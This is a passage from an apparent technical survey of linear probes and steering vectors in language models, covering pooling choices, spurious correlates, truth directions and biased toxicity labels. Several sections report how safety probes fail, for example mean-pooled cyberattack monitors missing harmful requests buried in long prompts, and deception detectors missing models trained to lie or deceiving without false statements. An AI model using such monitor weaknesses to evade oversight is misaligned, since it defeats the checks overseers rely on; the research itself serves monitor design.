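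The same may not hold for a language model. GTE's training adjusted the averaged vector until it distinguished texts, which encouraged useful information to end up there. GPT-2 had no such training, so BERT, with a value of 0.396, may be the better comparison. Further training also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since one encoder in the study had a higher value than the model it came from (0.313 against 0.242). The measure covers only the geometry of the states, so two texts with a high value may still differ little in the attribute of interest.

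### Other ways to pool

Most alternatives to mean pooling try to stop a few relevant tokens from disappearing among the others. With $s_t$ for the linear score of token $t$, the common ones are:

| Pooling | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1T\sum_t s_t$ |
| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Max | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot h_t)$, with weights $a_t=e^{q\cdot h_t}/\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}$ |
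| Moving average | $\max_t E_t$, with $E_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ |
| Rolling window | the highest average score of any $n$ consecutive tokens |

Max pooling avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on longer texts, which offer more chances of a high score. If ordinary tokens have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and ten relevant tokens score 5 points higher, the highest of 100 ordinary scores is typically about 5 and the highest of the ten relevant scores about 8. A threshold of 6.5 separates them well at this length. Only 6 percent of ordinary 100-token texts exceed it, but 99.7 percent of ordinary 10,000-token texts do.

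A rolling window of ten tokens is a compromise. The average of ten ordinary tokens has a standard deviation of 0.63, so hardly any of 10,000 such windows will exceed 3, while a window that covers all ten relevant tokens averages 5. This works if the relevant tokens are next to each other, but if they are far apart, each window contains at most one, which raises its average by only 0.5.

The moving average is meant to do something similar but has a much shorter memory. With the usual $\alpha=0.5$, the last three tokens receive seven eighths of the weight, so the method behaves more like max pooling.

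Attention pooling learns a second vector, $q$, which determines how much each token counts. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If $q\cdot h_t$ is 5 higher for the ten relevant tokens than for the others, each gets $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 94 percent of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 13 percent at 10,000 tokens, and 0.15 percent at a million.

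### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods at that scale with their cyberattack probes for Gemini, most of which learned from short prompts only. The long test prompts contained large amounts of ordinary code and were close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The thresholds came from short prompts as well. The figures are percentages:

| Probe | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
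|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Moving average, linear | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Rolling window with attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The most informative comparison is between the mean-pooled and moving-average linear probes, which learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores of a new text. Replacing mean pooling with a moving average reduced the share of missed requests in long prompts from 99.13 to 1.73 percent. The token scores therefore contained the evidence of these requests, and mean pooling removed it.

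The moving-average probe also raised a false alarm on more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed request. Their weighted error, which also covers several other kinds of prompt, was 6.18 percent for the mean-pooled probe and 8.63 percent for the moving-average probe. The mean-pooled probe therefore scored better, even though it missed nearly every harmful request in long prompts and the moving-average probe found nearly all of them. The rolling-window probe did better than either, at 2.64 percent.

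Max pooling failed as the calculation above predicts. One probe that added up the maxima of 20 separate scores flagged every harmful long prompt but also 82.14 percent of the ordinary ones.

Kramár and colleagues' figures show that attention pooling missed most requests on long inputs and raised no false alarms, although their text says it triggers too often. Dilution would produce this pattern. Training on long prompts solved the problem at 22 times the training cost, presumably because the probe learned to weight relevant tokens more heavily. A mean-pooled linear probe can't make this adjustment because it weights every token equally.

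The attention and rolling-window probes also pass each hidden state through a small neural network before pooling, which may explain part of their advantage over the linear probes. The same study found that several changes in the prompts besides length also affect performance.

### Where averaging does as well or better

On texts of ordinary length, no method wins consistently. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a study mainly of whether the best direction for detection is also the best for steering, compared three kinds of pooling on two attributes. One was whether an answer to a question is true, and the other was the sentiment of the first 120 words of a Yelp review. The AUROCs on held-out texts were:

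| Attribute | Model | Last token | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.890 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.928 |

Mean pooling was slightly better for sentiment in all three models, though none of the differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It was worse for truthfulness, significantly so in Llama and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is expressed throughout the review. A claim, by contrast, usually becomes true or false only with its last words, so the earlier states contribute little.

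Max pooling did poorly in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, but it might do better with a direction fit to individual tokens, which they did not try. They computed the direction from last-token states and then applied it to every token, where the states have different averages and spreads. They also tried max pooling with a direction from averaged states, which never beat the last token.

Hazenoot and colleagues classified single sentences from company reports and news articles. Max pooling worked best for social and governance topics and the last token for environmental ones, but mean pooling best tracked the number of relevant sentences in a paragraph. Detecting whether a topic occurs may therefore require a different pooling of the same hidden states than measuring how much of a report it takes up.

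The most favourable results for plain averaging come from DNA models. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compares pooling methods on five models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Mean pooling matched or beat attention pooling on all five. The difference was at most 0.006 on four of them, but on NTv3 mean pooling scored 0.602 and attention pooling 0.441. Attention pooling has more parameters to fit, and with limited data it can learn to focus on the wrong positions. Goodfire also credits mean pooling with preventing overfitting on long sequences, though it proposes replacing it. It is uncertain whether this carries over to text, since DNA has nothing like a last word that completes a claim.

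A probe's detection accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well it steers. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), mean-pooled probes were less accurate than attention probes at recognising combinations of colour and shape. But when the probes' weight vectors were used for steering, the mean-pooled ones worked better than those from attention probes without regularization. Another method always outperformed both.

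Some comparisons fail because of rounding errors. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) corrects an earlier version in which average pooling had scored near chance. The program had computed the class scores in a 16-bit format. The scores were in the thousands, where neighbouring numbers in that format are 8 to 16 apart, so rounding could erase the difference of about 1 that decided the prediction.

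### Which tokens to average

"The average over a text" is ambiguous when a user wrote part of the text and the model wrote the rest. PPLM averages over both the prompt and the continuation. In a chat with a 300-token prompt and a 20-token reply, such an average gives the reply only about 6 percent of the weight. The classifier may then learn to recognise the kind of request that leads to a certain reply, which helps predict the reply but not judge it.

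The right tokens to average over depend on what the label describes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged only over the reply when their probes predicted whether a separate safety model would classify an exchange as unsafe. To predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, they averaged over all the tokens generated so far, usually the first 128. Sadeghi and Becker left the question out of the average when they tested whether an answer was true, but averaged over the whole review for sentiment.

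The choice of which tokens to average does not always matter much. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, leaving out the prompt raised the AUROC of one version of the probe from 0.877 to 0.892 and lowered that of another from 0.906 to 0.895.

The choice of which tokens to average over affects what a steering vector represents. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and under instructions that discouraged it. They then averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and took the difference between the means of the two sets. A vector averaged over the prompts would reflect the wording of the instructions, and they report that vectors from the answers steered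 better.

Leaving out the prompt doesn't fully remove its influence. Attention carries information from the instructions into every token of the answer, so the mean difference may still reflect the instruction to flatter as well as the flattery itself. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors, which they had computed from averaged answers, to predict a trait before the model had written anything. They did this by measuring the hidden state of the prompt's last token along the trait's vector.

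## Whether the classifier learned the attribute or something that goes with it

The steering vector that Chen and colleagues computed for flattery may partly represent the instruction to flatter, because flattery and the instruction occurred together in their data. A trained classifier can likewise detect something that usually accompanies the attribute instead of the attribute itself. Held-out texts from the same collection don't reveal this, because the two occur together there too. Testing the third premise, that the classifier learned the attribute itself, requires texts in which one occurs without the other.

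### Three kinds of failure

A sentiment classifier may do well on held-out film reviews and still fail elsewhere, for three quite different reasons.

A classifier may be used on texts unlike those it was trained on, even when the attribute is the same. PPLM trained its sentiment classifier on film reviews and then used it to steer sentences about potatoes and lakes. The hidden states of a sentence praising a potato may lie in a region where the classifier had no training data. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes for truthfulness transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the transfer significantly, so the model still had the information, but not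 in the state that the probe had used.

A user may also want a narrower attribute than the one in the labels, or a combination of several. "The camera is superb, but the battery is dreadful" is positive about the camera and negative about the battery, and a classifier that gives each text a single score can be right about only one. Sarcasm combines favourable wording with an unfavourable meaning, and a sentiment classifier can't pick it out. Sarcastic remarks score like sincere praise if the score depends on the wording, and like plain complaints if it depends on the meaning. More reviews with the same labels would not help, because the labels don't mark which remarks are sarcastic.

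Finally, someone may apply the classifier to an attribute that its training labels didn't cover, such as formality. Suppose its weight vector is $w=(1,0)$, formal texts have the hidden states $(x,1)$, and informal texts have $(x,-1)$, where $x$ has the same distribution in both groups. The score is $x$ plus a constant for every text, so the AUROC for formality is 0.5, and no threshold can improve on guessing.

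A similar calculation shows how steering for one attribute affects the classifier for another. Adding $\alpha w_a$ to a hidden state changes the score of a classifier with weights $w_b$ by

$$w_b\cdot(h+\alpha w_a)-w_b\cdot h=\alpha\,w_b\cdot w_a.$$

If the weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ are at right angles, steering along $w_a$ does not change the score from $w_b$. With $w_a=(1,0)$, $w_b=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\alpha=2$, that score rises by 1.2. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical dot product of 0.03 for unit vectors, but the directions of real attributes are not random.

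A classifier can seem to detect an attribute that steering along its direction doesn't affect, because detection depends on a different dot product, $w_a\cdot\delta_b$, where $\delta_b$ is the mean difference for the other attribute. Suppose formal texts also tend to be favourable, so that $\delta_b=(1,1)$, while the formality classifier uses only the second coordinate, $w_b=(0,1)$. A sentiment classifier with $w_a=(1,0)$ then gives formal texts a higher average score, but steering along $w_a$ leaves the formality score unchanged.

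Many lie detectors are probes for false statements, so their labels describe falsehood rather than deception. A true statement can also mislead. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceived without stating a falsehood, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss.

### A correlate that fits 95 percent of the training texts

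Suppose favourable film reviews usually name an actor and unfavourable ones usually don't. Let each review's averaged hidden state have two coordinates, each either 1 or −1. The first coordinate is the model's representation of sentiment, which is imperfect and matches the label in 90 percent of reviews. The second is 1 if the review names an actor and −1 otherwise, and it matches the label in 95 percent. If both labels are equally common and the two coordinates err independently, the best linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight that depends only on its share of matches, $r$:

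$$w_i=\ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i},\qquad w=(\ln 9,\ \ln 19)\approx(2.20,\ 2.94),\qquad b=0.$$

When the two coordinates disagree, the actor's name decides. A favourable review that names nobody scores about −0.7 and counts as unfavourable, even if the model represents its sentiment correctly. The results for new texts depend on how often the name still matches the label:

| New texts | Name matches the label | Accuracy | AUROC |
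|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training texts | 95% | 95% | 0.99 |
| Name unrelated to sentiment | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Relation reversed | 5% | 5% | 0.09 |

A classifier using only the sentiment coordinate would be 90 percent accurate in all three rows. This is below the 95 percent reached on the training texts, so training does not favor it.

The mistake also affects steering. Pushing the hidden state along $w$ moves it 2.94 units towards naming actors for every 2.20 units towards praise. A correlate of this kind may explain why PPLM continued "The food is awful" with praise for a rock musical, though a single sample isn't enough to establish the cause.

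### Toxicity labels and harmless text about minorities

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when a learned correlate is used to steer a model. Xu and colleagues made GPT-2 medium less toxic in four ways: with PPLM, with GeDi, by further training on harmless comments, and by generating ten texts and keeping the one that PPLM's classifier rated least toxic. The labelled data for all four came from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, excluding those that between 10 and 50 percent of annotators had called toxic.

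For the first three methods, they then measured the altered model's perplexity on existing tweets. An ideal method would raise perplexity on toxic tweets and leave it unchanged on harmless ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English (Xu and colleagues' label, in contrast to African American English) and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Logarithms give a fairer comparison because perplexity is an exponential. The average log-probability of a token fell by 0.74 for the White-aligned tweets and by 1.46, about twice as much, for the tweets about minorities.

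Part of the damage probably comes from distribution shift, as Xu and colleagues point out, because the training texts were comments and the test texts were tweets. That shift affects both sets of tweets, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. But the tweets about minorities came from a separate collection and may also have differed in subject and style.

The test with African American English controls for content better, because its tweets were equivalents of the White-aligned ones. Detoxification again raised perplexity disproportionately on the African American English tweets, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on these tweets as on the White-aligned ones. Under the strongest GeDi setting that Xu and colleagues tried, it was almost 400 times as high.

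Crowdworkers saw the same pattern in generated text. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety of English, had the models continue them, and asked the workers to compare the continuations with plain GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity. Text quality was consistently lower after openings in African American English, and the largest drop was in relevance, because the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

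Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two biases in the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups, though harmless, often appear in toxic text. A classifier trained on such data treats dialect and group names as signs of toxicity, and PPLM's gradient then steers the model away from them.

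Their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they rely on earlier studies of the labels and did not repeat the experiment with corrected ones. But further training on harmless comments caused the same kind of damage. That training used the same labelled data as PPLM but no classifier of hidden states, which supports their conclusion that the damage comes from the data and not from this method alone. They expect similar harm from other ways of controlling text, and from sentiment labels as well as toxicity labels. A better classifier would not solve the problem and might reproduce the labels' bias more faithfully.

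### Truth and the word "not"

Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether probes for truthfulness detect truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They trained a small nonlinear network on the last token's hidden state, but it can learn a correlate of truth instead of truth, as can a linear classifier on averaged hidden states. To keep their network from relying on the topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

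Average accuracy at the best layers was 71 percent for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT reached only 54 percent, so the larger models' hidden states contained useful information. Accuracy was lower on 245 statements generated by OPT, at 56 to 64 percent depending on the layer. Choosing a better threshold using some of these statements raised accuracy on the rest to between 65 and 71 percent.

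Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers:

| Accuracy (%) | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated statements | 37–41 | 43–56 |
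| Negated statements, after adding negations on the other subject to the training data | 53–60 | 57–63 |

About half the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 37 to 41 percent is worse than guessing. A classifier that completely ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the plain one, so its accuracy would be 17 to 19 percent. The actual classifiers did better than that, but not as well as they would have if they had handled "not" correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned something that goes with truth in plain statements.

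They also doubt that better training data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and those are mostly uncontroversial and easy to check. On such statements, "true", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online" give the same labels, so the training data cannot determine which of the three a classifier learns.

Training a probe without labels didn't help either. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to one. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to recognise negation, which fully meets the training requirement, but it told true statements from false ones with only 55 percent accuracy.

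In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested a correlate that would explain such failures, and suggested removing it by training on both plain and negated statements. The correlate is how closely the things named in a statement are associated. Paris and France are as closely associated in "Paris is not in France", which is false, as in "Paris is in France", which is true. The correlate in the actor example could behave the same way, matching the label in 95 percent of plain statements and 5 percent of negated ones. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the correlate matches the label half the time overall, so its weight is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$ and the classifier uses only the coordinate for the attribute.

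In tests on Llama 2, training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly with other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though most of the test sets looked nothing like either. In the two larger models, probes trained only on these number comparisons judged whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning with more than 95 percent accuracy. Number comparisons and translations have little in common besides being true or false, so this is good evidence for a shared direction.

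Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were just detecting probable text. Truth correlated with the model's log-probability at 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict, so probability alone can't explain the truth probes' success. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot separate truth from common belief using such simple statements.

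Levinstein and Herrmann had also added negated statements, with much less success, possibly because they added only 550 to about 16,000 plain ones. With those proportions, the correlate in the example would still match the label 92 percent of the time and have a larger weight than the attribute (2.44 versus 2.20). Their model and type of classifier also differed from Marks and Tegmark's, so the small share of negated statements may be only part of the explanation.

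### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $\pi$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the hidden state is

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau\pi\,t_P.$$

The direction $t_G$ indicates truth in both plain and negated statements. The direction $t_P$ indicates truth in plain statements but falsehood in negated ones, so it represents the exclusive-or of truth and negation.

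A mean difference computed from plain statements points along $t_G+t_P$. When a probe uses this direction on negated statements, the gap between the scores of true and false ones is

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot 2(t_G-t_P)=2\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big).$$

On negated statements, the probe works if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$ and confuses true with false if $t_P$ is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes $t_P$ from the mean difference. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates the two directions separately. *Truth is Universal* reports that this classifier, trained only on simple statements, detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression.

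In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on plain statements about cities. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied. In the middle layers $t_G$ became dominant and the probes worked on negations too, which is the order the formula predicts.

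Accuracy on plain statements is therefore not enough to choose a layer. A probe from layer 7 and one from a middle layer do equally well on those statements, but only the middle-layer probe stays accurate when statements contain the word "not".

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, extended such tests to more complex attributes. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. For each attribute they compared the mean difference with logistic regression, which is how one usually trains a linear classifier, and they varied the pooling. They tested every probe on held-out examples of the training kind and on different material. The AUROCs were:

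| Test texts | Mean difference, last token | Mean difference, averaged | Logistic, last token | Logistic, averaged | Logistic, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same kind | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes, same kind | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
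| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, same kind | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

The best way to compute the direction depended on the pooling. With averaged states, logistic regression transferred better than the mean difference to three of the four new test sets. With last-token states, the mean difference did better on three and tied on the fourth. The kind of test text usually affected the results more than the pooling or the method did. AI Liar has only 54 examples, so its figures are the least certain.

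The two deception tests suggest that those probes had mostly learned to recognise contexts that call for deception, and could only slightly distinguish deceptive replies from honest ones. In the training pairs, a system prompt described the assistant as honest or deceptive, and the assistant's words, the beginning of a true fact, were the same in both. AI Liar has the same structure, with identical answers that are honest or deceptive depending on the situation in the prompt. In Roleplaying, the two members of a pair share a scenario that includes a motive to lie, and only the replies differ. A probe that detected only the context would score both members about equally, for an AUROC near 0.5. The actual values on Roleplaying were 0.55 to 0.71.

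For high-stakes situations, the training examples were single messages written by GPT-4o, while the new test used real conversations with several turns. The averaged logistic probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.774, and the loss is greater for a monitor that can tolerate few false alarms. With a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary texts, the probe found only 5 percent of high-stakes texts, down from 86 percent.

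Sycophancy in this study is a combined attribute, because a reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with the user and the user is wrong. To discourage the probes from detecting mere agreement, Bajwa and Poesio included honest agreement with correct users, which made up 29 percent of the non-sycophantic examples. They acknowledge that they did not check whether this worked, but their figures allow a rough check. A probe that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the 71 percent of other replies that disagree, and would tie with the 29 percent that agree. Its AUROC would be

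$$0.71+\frac{0.29}{2}=0.855.$$

On held-out examples like those used in training, all five probes scored at least 0.928, so they had learned more than agreement. On arithmetic they scored between 0.802 and 0.879, about what agreement alone would give if that test has a similar share of honest agreement. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a detector of agreement would find about 3.4 percent of sycophantic replies. Four of the probes found between 2 and 5 percent. The fifth, the mean difference on the last token, found 20 percent, and it alone seems to have carried much of the combined attribute over to arithmetic.

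Earlier probes for 70-billion-parameter models did much better on two of these tests, with AUROCs of about 0.96 on both Roleplaying and the real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but they also cite a direct comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That gain of 0.03 is far smaller than the gap of about 0.2 on the real conversations, so other differences between the studies probably matter too.

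### What more varied training data repairs

Varied data work best when someone has identified the correlate and can vary it independently of the attribute, as with negation. This may not take much new data. In the actor example, if new reviews in which the name is unrelated to sentiment replace a ninth of the training set, the name matches the label in 90 percent of reviews, and the classifier gives the name and sentiment equal weight. With any more such reviews, the classifier follows sentiment when the two disagree. But the name keeps some weight until it is unrelated to sentiment across the whole training set, so steering would still add a few actors.

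Varied training data can also help when nobody knows what the correlates are, because something that goes with truth in one dataset is unlikely to do so in dozens of others. According to Poulis and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that truth probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, and that training on more than 40 datasets improved the transfer. Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a boundary between true and false that holds across tasks.

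Varying the datasets does not remove a correlate that is present in all of them. For example, researchers often obtain lies by asking a model to lie. For a lie-detection test, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. The instruction can leave traces in the reply's hidden states, so the study also scores its probes on other kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

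*Did You Lie* trained 13 models to lie without being instructed to. Detectors that used hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were prompted to lie. This may be because the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, or because the extra training changed the hidden states in other ways.

More data cannot correct consistent labeling errors. Random errors average out as a dataset grows, but if annotators keep mistaking a dialect for abuse, each new batch of comments reinforces the false link between the two. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation, which may cost more, and training methods that account for biased labels, though they describe these methods as far from perfect.

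Training data cannot supply information that the chosen layer lacks. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable only in later layers when judging a statement required arithmetic or counting through a list, and that transfer became much worse as the number of steps increased. In such cases, a different layer or a stronger model may help more than additional examples.

Even after a direction passes many tests, there is some doubt about what it represents. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might be a combination of other features that would fail on different texts. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible shift in the data, though the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies. Popular misconceptions could help to separate truth from common belief,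 since they are widely believed but false. But the labellers have to know that they are false. If the labellers shared a misconception, they would label it as true, and the classifier would be trained to call it true.

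## Why the direction that detects an attribute may not change it

A classifier can learn the right attribute and still have a weight vector that steers poorly. Training picks weights that separate texts with the attribute from texts without it, but does not measure how adding those weights to a hidden state changes what the model writes. The fourth premise, that the direction which detects an attribute also changes it, therefore needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from comparing a detecting direction with the mean difference.

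### Two directions from the same texts

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference, and let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, the matrix of how much the hidden states of texts in the same class vary along each coordinate and how far the coordinates vary together. The Fisher discriminant is

$$w_F=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The linear discriminant is the direction that gives the widest gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within a class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction when it has enough texts. While the discriminant is for sorting texts, the mean difference is for moving a hidden state, because adding it to the average hidden state of texts without the attribute gives the average for texts with it.

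Suppose $\Delta\mu=(1,1)$ and the two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Then $w_F=(1,100)$, or about $(0.01,1)$ at unit length. The class means differ equally in both coordinates, but the second is much less noisy, so the discriminant relies almost entirely on it. The discriminant's AUROC is almost exactly 1, while the mean difference, which weights both coordinates equally, has an AUROC of 0.92.

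Now suppose the model's output depends only on the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the discriminant moves that coordinate by 0.01, while a push of the same length along the mean difference moves it by 0.71. A push of length 71 along the discriminant would also move it by 0.71, but would move the second coordinate by 71, when that coordinate normally varies by about 0.1 within a class. The later layers would then receive a hidden state unlike any that a real text produces.

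If the output depended on the second coordinate instead, the discriminant would do better, because it would move that coordinate by 1 and the mean difference would move it by only 0.71. The later layers determine which coordinates affect the output, and neither formula uses any information about those layers. The mean difference is the safer guess in this example because it moves both coordinates by a useful amount.

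### Weights that cancel noise

A classifier can even put a large weight on a coordinate that has nothing to do with the attribute. Suppose the first coordinate is the sum of a text's sentiment and its formality, and the second reflects formality alone. Formality varies a lot and is unrelated to sentiment, so the classes differ only in the first coordinate. With a little independent noise in each coordinate, the numbers might be

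$$\Delta\mu=(1,0),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&1\\1&1.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_F\propto(1.01,\,-1).$$

The discriminant subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the formality and leaves the sentiment. This raises the AUROC from 0.76 to almost 1. As a steering vector, however, it lowers the second coordinate, which represents formality, about as much as it raises the first.

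The same problem arises in brain imaging, where a classifier may give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) showed that multiplying a classifier's weights by $\Sigma_h$, the covariance of all the data with both classes together, gives the pattern that the signal produces in the data. In the example, with equally common classes, $\Sigma_h w_F$ is proportional to $(1,0)$, so its formality coordinate is zero.

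Sadeghi and Becker apply this result to the Fisher discriminant. If a share $\pi$ of the texts has the attribute, then $\Sigma_h=\Sigma+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{\top}$, and therefore

$$\Sigma_h w_F=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is a single number, so the pattern for the best linear detector is the mean difference. This is a reason to try steering with the mean difference, but the mean difference describes only how hidden states vary with the attribute. Experiments are needed to show whether pushing the hidden states in that direction changes the model's output.

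### A family of directions between the two

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most direct test so far. They used a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives the discriminant and a very large one the mean difference. They state $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, $\tau$ is 0.505 and the family looks like this:

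| $\lambda$ | Unit vector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.01, 1.00) | above 0.999 |
| $\tau$ | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.996 |
| $10\tau$ | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.94 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.92 |

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, usually more than there are training texts. In that case, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so a detector of this form needs $\lambda > 0$.

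Sadeghi and Becker tested each of 14 directions both as a detector and as a steering vector on held-out questions and reviews. They used the same models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B) and the same two attributes, truthfulness and sentiment, as in their comparison of pooling methods, and chose a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The questions for truthfulness came from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. They measured steering towards truth by the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they took the first 24 words of a review, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering raised the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

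Steering harder changes the model's predictions more, even on text unrelated to the attribute, so a direction could appear to steer well only because it disturbs the model more. They therefore compared all directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average KL divergence that steering caused in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The KL levels they chose were low, between 0.0013 and 0.0028, so the results describe gentle steering. At a quarter to four times these levels, the directions that steered most strongly were still closer to the mean difference than the $\lambda=\tau$ direction was.

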